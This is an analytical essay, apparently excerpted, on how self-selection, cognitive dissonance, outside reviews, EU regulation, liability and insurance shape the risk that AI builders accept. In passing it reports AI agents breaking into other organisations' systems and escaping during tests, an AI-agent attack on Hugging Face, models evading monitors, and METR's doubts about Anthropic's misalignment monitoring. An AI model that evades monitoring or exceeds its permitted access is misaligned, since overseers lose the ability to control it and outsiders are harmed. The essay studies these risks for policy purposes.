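If the company starts with 60 people like Ada and 40 like Ben, its average limit is 9.2%. Once the 60 leave, the average rises to 20%, and the people who would have objected to a 10% risk are gone.

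Outsiders may hear the news too. Someone who would accept a 12% risk but stayed away because they estimated it at 15% now joins, having learned that the risk is within their limit. Once everyone believes the same number, only differences in acceptable limits affect who joins, so perfect information would replace selection for low risk estimates with selection for high risk appetite.

The population from the survey design above illustrates how large this effect could be. Among qualified people, the typical estimate and the typical limit were both 5%, and estimates varied more than limits.

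| | Share who join | Typical estimate of those who join | Typical limit of those who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on their own estimates | 50% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Everyone learns that the risk is 5% | 50% | 5% | 8.7% |
| Everyone learns that the risk is 10% | 16% | 10% | 14.4% |

If the risk is 5%, the project keeps the same number of people. Some leave because they had underestimated the danger and won't accept it, and people who had overestimated it replace them. If the risk is 10%, the project loses about two-thirds of its staff, which might be enough to stop it. If it can continue without them, only a rule limiting the risk allowed would restrain the people who remain.

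Ada may also stay if she believes that her company's rivals are worse. She then needs to know how much her company raises or lowers the total risk, and she can't learn that from a report on one company.

### Warnings that contain no news

Viscusi argues that a warning works if it gives people new information convincingly, and that reminders mostly fail. An American campaign used advertising, education and incentives to promote seat belts, which drivers already knew were safer. After two years, the share of people wearing them had risen only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

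The labels gave chemical workers new information, since they could not have known the properties of a substance they had never handled. Most people at a frontier AI company have already heard the usual arguments about extinction, so repeating them would be more like the seat belt campaign. Evidence that only a few people have seen, such as the results of a test on an unreleased model, would be more likely to give them new information, as the labels did for chemical workers.

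Accurate information can also lead people to take more risk. In a survey of 206 people, smokers put the chance that smoking kills a smoker at 47%, and non-smokers put it at 56%. Viscusi gives a scientific estimate of 18% to 36%. The smokers' estimates were lower, as low-estimate selection would predict, but still too high. Viscusi calculates that smoking would rise by about 8% if people believed that the risk of lung cancer was 5% instead of 42%.

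The same could be true of AI. A survey might find that staff put the risk at 2% and outsiders at 10%, but it could not show which group was closer to the truth. If the true risk were 1%, telling everyone would lead more people to join the companies.

Experts also disagree about AI, and people tend to take such disagreement as a bad sign. In another experiment Viscusi reports, two experts gave different figures for the risk of a nerve disease from air pollution. Participants treated estimates of 150 and 200 cases per million as equivalent to a known risk of 178. When the estimates were 110 and 240, the equivalent rose to 191, although the average was 175 both times. An outside reviewer who disagrees with a company might therefore worry people even if the average opinion stays the same. But the company's employees might react differently because, unlike these participants, they have a stake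 in the answer.

### Workers who come to believe that a job is safe

In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens explained why having a stake matters. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with what they have done. Someone who considers himself sensible but has taken a dangerous job can relieve this discomfort by deciding that the job is safe. As FEE, an American foundation for economic education, summarises the model, higher wages attract workers to hazardous jobs, and the workers later convince themselves that the jobs are safe. They then do not buy the available safety equipment.

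Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs (for example, by choosing whom to listen to), and that beliefs tend to last once adopted. These assumptions are enough to make denial a reasonable choice.

In a hypothetical job, a worker has a 10% chance each year of an accident that would cost him $20,000, an average loss of $2,000 a year. Nothing can prevent the accident in the first year, but in the second, equipment that prevents it goes on sale for $500. A worker who keeps the danger in mind will buy it and be $1,500 better off on average, but he must first spend a year afraid. If that year of fear is as bad for him as losing $1,800, he does better to persuade himself at the start that the job is safe, and he then sees no reason to buy the equipment when it arrives.

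A law that makes everyone use the equipment would cost this worker $500 and save him $2,000. Akerlof and Dickens used the model to argue for such safety laws, which protect people even if they don't believe they need it.

Dissonance is easy to mistake for selection in a survey, because a colleague who talked himself down from 15% to 1% after joining gives the same answer as Ada. But the two should react differently to evidence that the risk is higher. Ada has no particular reason to resist it, at least when she is choosing a job. Her colleague has already rejected the higher estimate because it was unpleasant to live with, so he may look for faults in any report that supports it.

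A company that wants its staff to judge the danger soberly should give them the evidence before they accept an offer, while they have no decision to defend. It could also let people who have never worked there judge whether a model is safe. An engineer who can resign without losing money or friends has less need to deny the danger, because leaving would also end the discomfort.

It is unclear how common this kind of denial is. Viscusi writes that nobody had specifically documented cognitive dissonance in responses to hazard warnings. The chemical workers don't fit the model well. Before they saw a label, they put their yearly risk of injury at about 10%, higher than the industry's accident rate of 6%. When they saw the labels for asbestos and TNT, they roughly tripled their estimates. But they were judging a chemical somebody else proposed to bring in, so they had no past choice to justify.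 A fairer test would give people bad news about a job they had chosen knowing it was dangerous.

### A public event at Harvard

The closest thing to a label experiment for AI took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

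Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people kept the same answer, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

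| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The arguments had the largest effect on people who had heard the least about them, as Viscusi's account of warnings predicts. Only two self-described experts changed their answers, so the decrease in that group may well be due to chance. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who did not, whereas in Field's survey of AI researchers, better-informed researchers were more worried.

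The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate was about 50% before anyone spoke, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that people who have just heard such a talk may feel social pressure to give a higher number. They had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and they did not ask the audience again later.

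For the question of who builds AI, the larger problem is that the estimates started at 50%. New information changes a decision only if it moves someone's estimate across their limit. Ada and Ben would both have stayed out at 50%, so a rise to 57% makes no difference to them. To find out whether arguments like these can change who joins, Kestin and Soares would have needed an audience of people with job offers who put the risk at 1%. They do suggest that career selection could be one reason AI researchers give low estimates.

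### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A company can also have outsiders check its own estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the catastrophic risks from the company's models. The part on misalignment argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to pervade their behavior, and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the harm if it did.

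Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

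The reason for a low estimate can matter more than the estimate. Two analysts could both put the risk from a model at 0.1% for different reasons. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is misaligned and a 10% chance that it could do catastrophic harm if it were, while the second puts those chances at 10% and 1%. If the next model is certainly capable of such harm and nothing else changes, the first analyst's estimate rises to 1% and the second's to 10%. Ada, with her limit of 2%, would keep working if she believed the first analyst and resign if she believed the second. METR's reasons are closer to the second analyst's, so its agreement about July's models gives little reassurance about later ones.

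The doubt about Anthropic's methods matters for a similar reason. Suppose a set of tests gives a low risk estimate for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. Someone who thought a model had a 15% chance of being dangerous should still put that chance at about 13% after seeing a low estimate.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Some of these examples led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

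Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. Even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers can't know how many critical reviews a company has blocked.

In November, METR reviewed another part of the report with much fuller access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and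 expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

More access did not mean that the public saw more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other companies develop AI faster. This is sensible, since publishing it could increase the danger, but an engineer at another company who reads the assessment mostly has to trust METR's conclusions. METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

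People who choose to work for an organisation like METR are probably more worried about AI than most engineers. Their agreement that the risk was low is therefore more persuasive than the same statement from Anthropic, and their criticism is somewhat less surprising.

Nobody has shown that any of these reviews changed who works at Anthropic. The company could find out by asking applicants for their risk estimates before and after they read a review.

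### Recorded forecasts and quiet years

An applicant's written estimate would also help explain later changes in her view. If she gives a much lower estimate a few years later, she and her employer can ask what she has learned in between. If neither can name anything, cognitive dissonance or the optimism of her colleagues becomes a more likely explanation. Without the record, she might believe she had always thought the risk was small.

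People can also compare a recorded estimate with events, but this hardly works for the catastrophe itself. Ada gives it a 1% chance and Ben gives it 15%. A good outcome is 0.99/0.85, or about 1.16, times as likely if Ada is right as if Ben is, so one project that ends well is almost no evidence either way. About 20 such projects would have to end well before the evidence favored Ada by 20 to one.

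Forecasts of smaller events are more useful. Ada and Ben could each estimate how likely a model is to misbehave in each of 20 ways in the coming year, such as by evading a monitor. If Ada gives each a 10% chance, Ben gives each 30%, and six happen, that result is about 22 times as likely on Ben's estimates as on Ada's, assuming the events are independent. This wouldn't prove Ben right about extinction, because someone can predict small failures well but be wrong about whether they lead to large ones.

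Kestin and Soares point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. Anyone whose low risk estimate rests on the belief that powerful AI is far away should raise that estimate after such a mistake. People who never wrote down a date can more easily tell themselves that they expected the result.

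In most dangerous jobs, workers can correct mistaken beliefs about risk through experience, without any forecasts. *Worker Learning and Compensating Differentials* (Viscusi and Moore, 1991) models a worker who tries a risky job without knowing exactly how risky it is. If he is not injured in the first period, he concludes that the job is safer than he thought and stays. If he is injured, he raises his estimate of the risk and may quit. A job with an uncertain risk can even be more attractive than one with a known risk of the same size, because he can leave if it turns out badly.

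People can learn about a catastrophe that happens only once only from the years in which it doesn't happen. Imagine an engineer who thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is 0.1% or 10%, so that her estimate is about 5%. After ten years without a catastrophe, her estimate falls to about 2.7%. Her reasoning is correct, but if the true risk is 10% a year, there is still a 35% chance of ten quiet years, and everyone who lives through them will be more confident. She also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. If AI becomes more capable every year, ten quiet years with weaker models are weak evidence about the next one. A plan to try the job and leave if it proves dangerous is useless if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe.

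Workers can also learn from accidents that happen to other people, as Viscusi and Moore note. The equivalent for AI is an incident that harms few people but could have been much worse, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July, which changed Amodei's view of what a group of AI agents could do. Companies that report such incidents promptly give their staff a chance to correct low estimates of the risk in time. An engineer who worries that she might explain an incident away could decide before she starts the job which kinds of incident would make her resign.

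## Remedies for high risk appetite: outside limits, liability and insurance

An engineer like Ben can keep working after reading every review and incident report, because he already thinks the risk is high and accepts it. To stop him, someone else has to limit the risk he can take or make him pay for it.

Suppose a government forbids any project with more than a 2% chance of catastrophe. The effect depends on whose estimate counts. If builders assess their own projects, Ada can continue because she puts the risk at 1%, but Ben has to stop because he puts it at 15%. If an independent reviewer assesses both projects and puts the risk at 10%, both builders have to stop.

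| Who goes ahead | Builders' own limits | Outside limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Builders' own estimates** | Ada and Ben | Ada |
| **Independent estimate of 10%** | Ben | nobody |

If outsiders set the risk limit but developers estimate their own risk, only the optimists remain. The rule also rewards dishonesty, since Ben can continue by reporting a risk of 1.9%.

The limit also has to apply to every company. If a rule shut down only the most careful company, people who had joined it because they distrusted its rivals would expect the world to become more dangerous.

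### Separate steps in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. In July 2025, the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show companies how to comply. The independent experts who led drafting of its safety and security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

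Companies that sign the chapter, online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, first estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each risk would be. Then, as a separate step, they decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria they have written down and justified. They promise to go ahead only if it is. Otherwise they have to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

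Before releasing a model, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable, what could make that reasoning fail, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. If Ada and Ben each ran a company and reported their numbers, an official who put the risk at 10% and wanted a limit of 2% could see that Ada's estimate was too low and that Ben's limit was too high. The official would then know to show Ada better evidence and challenge Ben's criteria.

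But companies don't have to report numbers. An estimate can be a label such as "moderate", and most of the criteria are capability levels, such as how much a model could help a novice make a weapon. Ada and Ben could both call the risk moderate and acceptable, and the official would not know which of them had underestimated it.

The chapter also requires companies to leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments. For example, tests may not have revealed everything a model can do, or people may find ways around the safeguards. If Ada's limit is 2% and estimates like hers can be too low by a factor of five, she should go ahead only if her estimate is below 0.4%. Her estimate is 1%, which is too high. A margin like this partly corrects for low-estimate selection even when no outsider supplies an estimate, but the company also chooses the size of the margin.

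According to the online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories to the code must have independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is similarly safe to one that already complies or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the AI Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Signing does not conclusively prove compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

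The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. Unlike a court awarding damages, the Commission can fine a company for a poor risk assessment before a catastrophe happens.

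The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, as the experts behind the safety chapter had recommended. An employee who discovers that her company has exceeded its own limit can now report it, rather than just resigning and leaving the decision to colleagues who accept more risk.

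The first real test concerns the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

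Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the rules have a serious gap, because a model that a company uses only to develop other models might never reach the European market but could still escape control.

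The regulator is also small. The drafters had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, but the unit that evaluates models had 36 shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Without enough staff to make its own estimates, the Office will mostly have to check whether a company's reasoning is internally consistent, as both Ada's and Ben's is.

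### Criticism of self-chosen limits

The simplest objection to the Code is that it lets companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* acknowledges that limits set by regulators would be more consistent, but points out that such limits are hard to define for every risk while the methods are so new.

A limit that a company sets for itself can still be useful. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a company which fixes its limit in advance cannot adjust it just before releasing a model. This protects people from a limit that gradually rises under commercial pressure, but not from one that was high from the start. Companies can also revise their criteria between releases, as long as they record what they changed and why.

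Few outsiders seem to have a say in these limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies of AI companies against practice in other industries. One company scored zero for how it chose its risk tolerance. The evaluators found no sign that it had asked the public or regulators what they would accept, or compared its limit with other industries' norms.

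Established risk management standards use explicit methods to decide how much risk is tolerable. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes, AI companies mostly use capability levels instead, as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. Many also count only marginal risk, the risk their model adds relative to a baseline, and they choose different baselines.

Counting only marginal risk is reasonable for a single company that can't control the others, but it fails when every company does it. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, each adding half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Each company can truthfully report that it stayed below a marginal limit of one point, even though together they added five. A limit of two points on the total would have stopped the fifth release.

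According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework defines acceptable AI risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system meets such a standard.

### A numerical goal for nuclear power

Regulators in other industries have put a number on acceptable risk. In 1986, after several years of workshops and public comment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*. It set a goal that, for the average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the goal is at most about 5 in 10 million a year. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer.

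Regulators can't observe such small risks directly, so the Commission also uses a more practical target. An accident that badly damages the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Operators estimate this frequency by working out how pumps, valves and power supplies could fail together, and the regulator's staff review the calculations. The goals guide the Commission's rules, but a plant that misses one does not automatically have to close.

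Five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That is one meltdown in about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate more than twice the American target. This rough comparison does not show that American plants missed the target, since most of these reactors were in other countries, but it is a reason for caution about accepting an operator's calculation on trust. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for their components.

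If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk of dying in it would equal the probability of the catastrophe. Ada's limit of 2%, if she ran the whole risk in one year, would be 40,000 times the nuclear goal. Even the limit of three in a million that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton would be six times that goal.

This does not prove that Ada's limit is too high. A power plant's neighbors could get electricity in other ways, whereas AI might double their lifespans, and much higher risks are acceptable in economic models of that gain. A regulator setting a risk limit for AI would therefore have to decide how much the public could gain as well as lose. Private and social limits often differ, which is a good reason not to leave that decision to the builders.

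### Liability and the builder's own estimate

Liability works without anyone choosing a limit on risk. If builders have to pay for the harm they cause, they will weigh it against their profits, even if they care nothing for other people. This addresses one reason builders may accept high risk, which is that they give little weight to harm to others.

But the cost a builder expects is their own risk estimate multiplied by the damages. If a catastrophe would cause $10 billion in damages, Ada expects to pay $100 million on average and Ben $1.5 billion. Liability therefore deters optimists least, and they may need restraint the most.

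Compulsory insurance replaces the builder's risk estimate with the insurer's. An insurer who puts the risk at 10% would charge Ada and Ben about $1 billion each, plus its own costs. Ada would pay ten times what she expected, and Ben would pay $500 million less than he expected.

Suppose each is considering a project that would earn a fixed profit before damages or insurance, and each cares only about the average payoff.

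| Profit from the project | Who goes ahead under liability | Who goes ahead with insurance at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $800 million | Ada | nobody |
| $1.2 billion | Ada | Ada and Ben |

If the insurer is right about the risk, Ada's smaller project costs the public more than it earns, and insurance stops her from going ahead. Ben's larger project earns more than the average damage it causes, and insurance lets him take it on. In this example, insurance remedies wrong estimates in both directions.

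Mandatory insurance can also restrain a high risk appetite. A 10% chance of owing $10 billion may not much deter someone who enjoys risk, but a premium is a certain cost that they must pay before they start.

A builder with full insurance has less reason to be careful, so the insurer has to inspect the work and charge more for careless practices. Independent reviews could help the insurer do this, but a reviewer working for the insurer would need to see information that companies now withhold from the public.

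Competition between insurers can also bring back low-estimate selection. Suppose five insurers put the risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%. Their average is 10%, but the insurer with the 2% estimate can offer the cover for $200 million, and Ada and Ben will both buy from it. The most optimistic insurer then sets the market price, just as the most optimistic engineers joined the project. A regulator could reduce the problem by making insurers hold enough capital to pay the claims, since investors who might lose that capital would want to check the estimate.

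### Losses that nobody can pay for

A company worth $2 billion can't lose more than $2 billion, whatever damage it does. With that limit, Ada expects to pay $20 million on average and Ben $300 million, and neither figure rises if the damage is $10 trillion instead of $10 billion. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave this as one reason to regulate some dangers in advance. Another was that whoever caused the harm might never be sued.

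Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so liability adds nothing to the cost that Ada or Ben expects from one. Insurance fails too, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction and could sell the cover for almost nothing.

Even a catastrophe that most people survived could exceed what insurers can pay. In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the filing.

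The nuclear industry has dealt with part of this problem by pooling its risks. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators must buy private insurance for each site, now about $500 million of coverage, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Because each operator may have to pay for another's accident, it has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the Fukushima accident cost well over $100 billion, and American victims would depend on Congress for compensation above the pool's limit.

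### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes a way to make companies pay for risking catastrophes that no court could deal with afterwards. He would apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI development, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. When an AI system caused a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would also award punitive damages, beyond what the victims need as compensation, for the risk the company had run. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either.

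Suppose a project has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as losing $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. It also has a 20% chance of first causing a smaller accident of the same kind. If the punitive damages for that accident are $50 billion, the company's expected cost is $10 billion, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe.

Ada might still think the smaller accident is unlikely. If she puts its chance at 1%, she expects to pay only $500 million. But small accidents happen often enough for her, or an insurer, to find out that she is wrong. Weil would also require companies to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems.

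The proposal would require a court to decide how likely an accident was to become a catastrophe, which experts would dispute. If a jury valued the catastrophe at $10 trillion, the damages would be $1 billion if that chance was 0.01% and $1 trillion if it was 10%. The company would also never pay if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use them to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. So an accident that did $100 million of damage would normally lead to less than $1 billion in punitive damages, far short of the $50 billion in the example. California also forbids companies to insure against punitive damages, so an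 insurer there could not take over estimating the risk from the company.

Some critics of AI liability would limit it instead. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy writer Dean Ball (2025) proposed that developers who meet the standards of government-authorised private bodies should be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. This would give companies clearer rules. But the bodies would compete for developers' business, so the government would have to stop them from lowering their safety standards to attract it.

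### Overconfident buyers of insurance

A traditional argument for compulsory insurance is that it can make everyone better off, even people who seem to pay too much. In *Overconfidence, Insurance, and Paternalism* (2007), Alvaro Sandroni and Francesco Squintani showed that this argument fails when enough people underestimate their own risk.

In the standard model, customers know how risky they are and insurers don't. If insurers offered full cover at a low price, high-risk people would buy it. So insurers limit the cover in the cheap policy, and high-risk people choose a more expensive one that covers everything. Low-risk people end up with less cover than they want. If the government makes everyone buy some basic cover at a single price, low-risk people subsidise high-risk people, but high-risk people are less tempted by the cheap policy. Insurers can then include more cover in that policy,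 and the extra cover can be worth more to low-risk people than the subsidy costs them.

Sandroni and Squintani added people to the model who are high-risk but believe they are low-risk. These overconfident people buy the cheap policy and drive up its price. If low-risk customers have a 5% chance of a loss, overconfident ones have a 20% chance, and equal numbers of both buy the policy, it has to cost 12.5 cents for each dollar of cover instead of 5. At that price, low-risk people may want so little cover that the insurers' limit no longer affects them. Compulsory cover then leaves them worse off, because they subsidize high-risk people and get nothing in return.

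A careful AI company could be in the same position. If insurers couldn't tell it from a company like Ada's, which believes its risk is 1% when it is really 10%, the careful company's premiums would help pay for Ada's accidents. It would have good reason to let an inspector in and ask for a lower premium.

The result is a weaker objection to compulsory insurance in AI than in most insurance markets. In the model, people insure against their own losses, but compulsory liability insurance for AI would mainly protect people outside the companies, so it could be worth having even if it left some of the companies worse off.

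### Negligence and recklessness

Criminal law distinguishes between people who miss a danger and people who accept it. In the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", while a negligent person "should be aware of" one but isn't. If the risk was 10% and a reasonable engineer would have known it, Ada was negligent. Ben knew about the risk, so he could be reckless.

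In the British case *R v G*, the outcome depended on whether recklessness requires awareness of the risk. In 2000, two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn out. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. A court convicted them of reckless arson under a rule that counted people as reckless even if they had never thought about an obvious risk. In 2003, the House of Lords quashed the convictions and held that a person is reckless only if they were aware of the risk and unreasonably took it.

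In a civil case, negligence is usually enough for victims to receive compensation. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand suggested in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), someone is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose Ada could have prevented a $10 billion accident by spending $500 million. She put the probability of the accident at 1%, so by her estimate the precaution was worth only $100 million. A court that thought a reasonable person would have put it at 10% would value the precaution at $1 billion and find her negligent, even if she sincerely believed her own estimate.

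Ben would argue that the risk was justified because he expected AI to cure diseases and end poverty. The law allows this defense, since only an unjustifiable risk can be reckless, but a jury decides whether the risk was justified. The court therefore uses its own estimate of the risk when judging Ada and its own limit on acceptable risk when judging Ben. In many American states, recklessness can also lead to punitive damages, so Ben could face heavier liability than Ada.

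This gives people a reason not to find out how dangerous their work is. American courts treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth much like someone who knows it, but deliberate avoidance is hard to prove. An engineer who gradually persuaded himself that his job was safe, as in Akerlof and Dickens's model, may never have decided to avoid learning the truth.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

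On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs were Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, The Alliance for Secure AI and the consumer organisation Public Citizen, which published *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

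Because the plaintiffs are seeking a court order rather than damages, they don't have to wait for a catastrophe or worry about whether a company could pay for one. If they won, the order would work like an outside limit.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs consider five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. A private plaintiff under this law must also have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023, the California Supreme Court ruled in a case against the insurer Aetna that an organisation can meet this condition if it had to spend its own resources responding to the practice. That ruling may help the four groups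 bringing this suit.

Much of the complaint consists of warnings from the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's 25% estimate, Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The plaintiffs also say that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm, and they cite the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents.

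These quotations make it easier for the plaintiffs to prove how large the risk is, since the defendants would have to contradict their own leaders. But the statements are weaker evidence than they appear. Amodei's figure may not describe Anthropic's own projects, and Altman's remark was more than a decade old. The complaint's quotation from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is much milder, mentioning only safety concerns and the importance of keeping control of superintelligence.

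The plaintiffs also object to the argument that rivals would build the technology anyway. Swenson reports them as saying that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products as inevitable. An order against all five companies would weaken the argument about rivals, because none of the five could cite the other four as a reason to continue. The order would not bind companies in China, or any American company outside the suit, so a high baseline risk could remain.

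As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. The legal theory is ambitious, and a judge may well think that Congress should decide whether to halt an industry.

Companies that try to agree on a limit among themselves risk antitrust suits. In September, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace, a suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). A limit set by law would largely remove this risk, because companies could follow the same rule without having to agree on one.

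### Lawsuits and candour about risk

A lawsuit that relies on leaders' warnings applies an outside limit to the builders' own risk estimates. In the table of Ada and Ben, this combination stops only Ben. If he had told a journalist that he put the risk at 15%, that statement could help to close his company, while Ada's 1% would help to defend hers. Ben's lawyer would therefore advise him to stop giving numbers.

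If many people took this advice, the two kinds of selection would become harder to tell apart. Almost everything the public knows about risk appetite inside AI companies comes from people like Hubinger, who volunteered a high estimate and kept working. Surveys would also become less informative, since employees may doubt that their answers will stay anonymous if a court asks for them.

Nobody has shown that the November suit has had this effect. The law also pushes companies towards disclosure, because a company that sells shares has to tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if it hides them. In September, the investor Azeem Azhar suggested that a sincere Anthropic would put catastrophic risk in its filing, and by November Anthropic had done so.

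Lawsuits can also reveal what people believed in private. In the 1990s, lawsuits against American tobacco companies uncovered millions of pages of internal documents, which showed that the companies had known much more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted. Similar documents from an AI company could show whether its leaders' private risk estimates were lower than their public ones, as critics suspect, or higher, as Coxon said. But employees who expect a court to read their messages may write fewer.

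Some safety systems protect people who report problems. Pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and the American aviation regulator generally does not use those reports to punish them. The EU's Code contains a weaker protection, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

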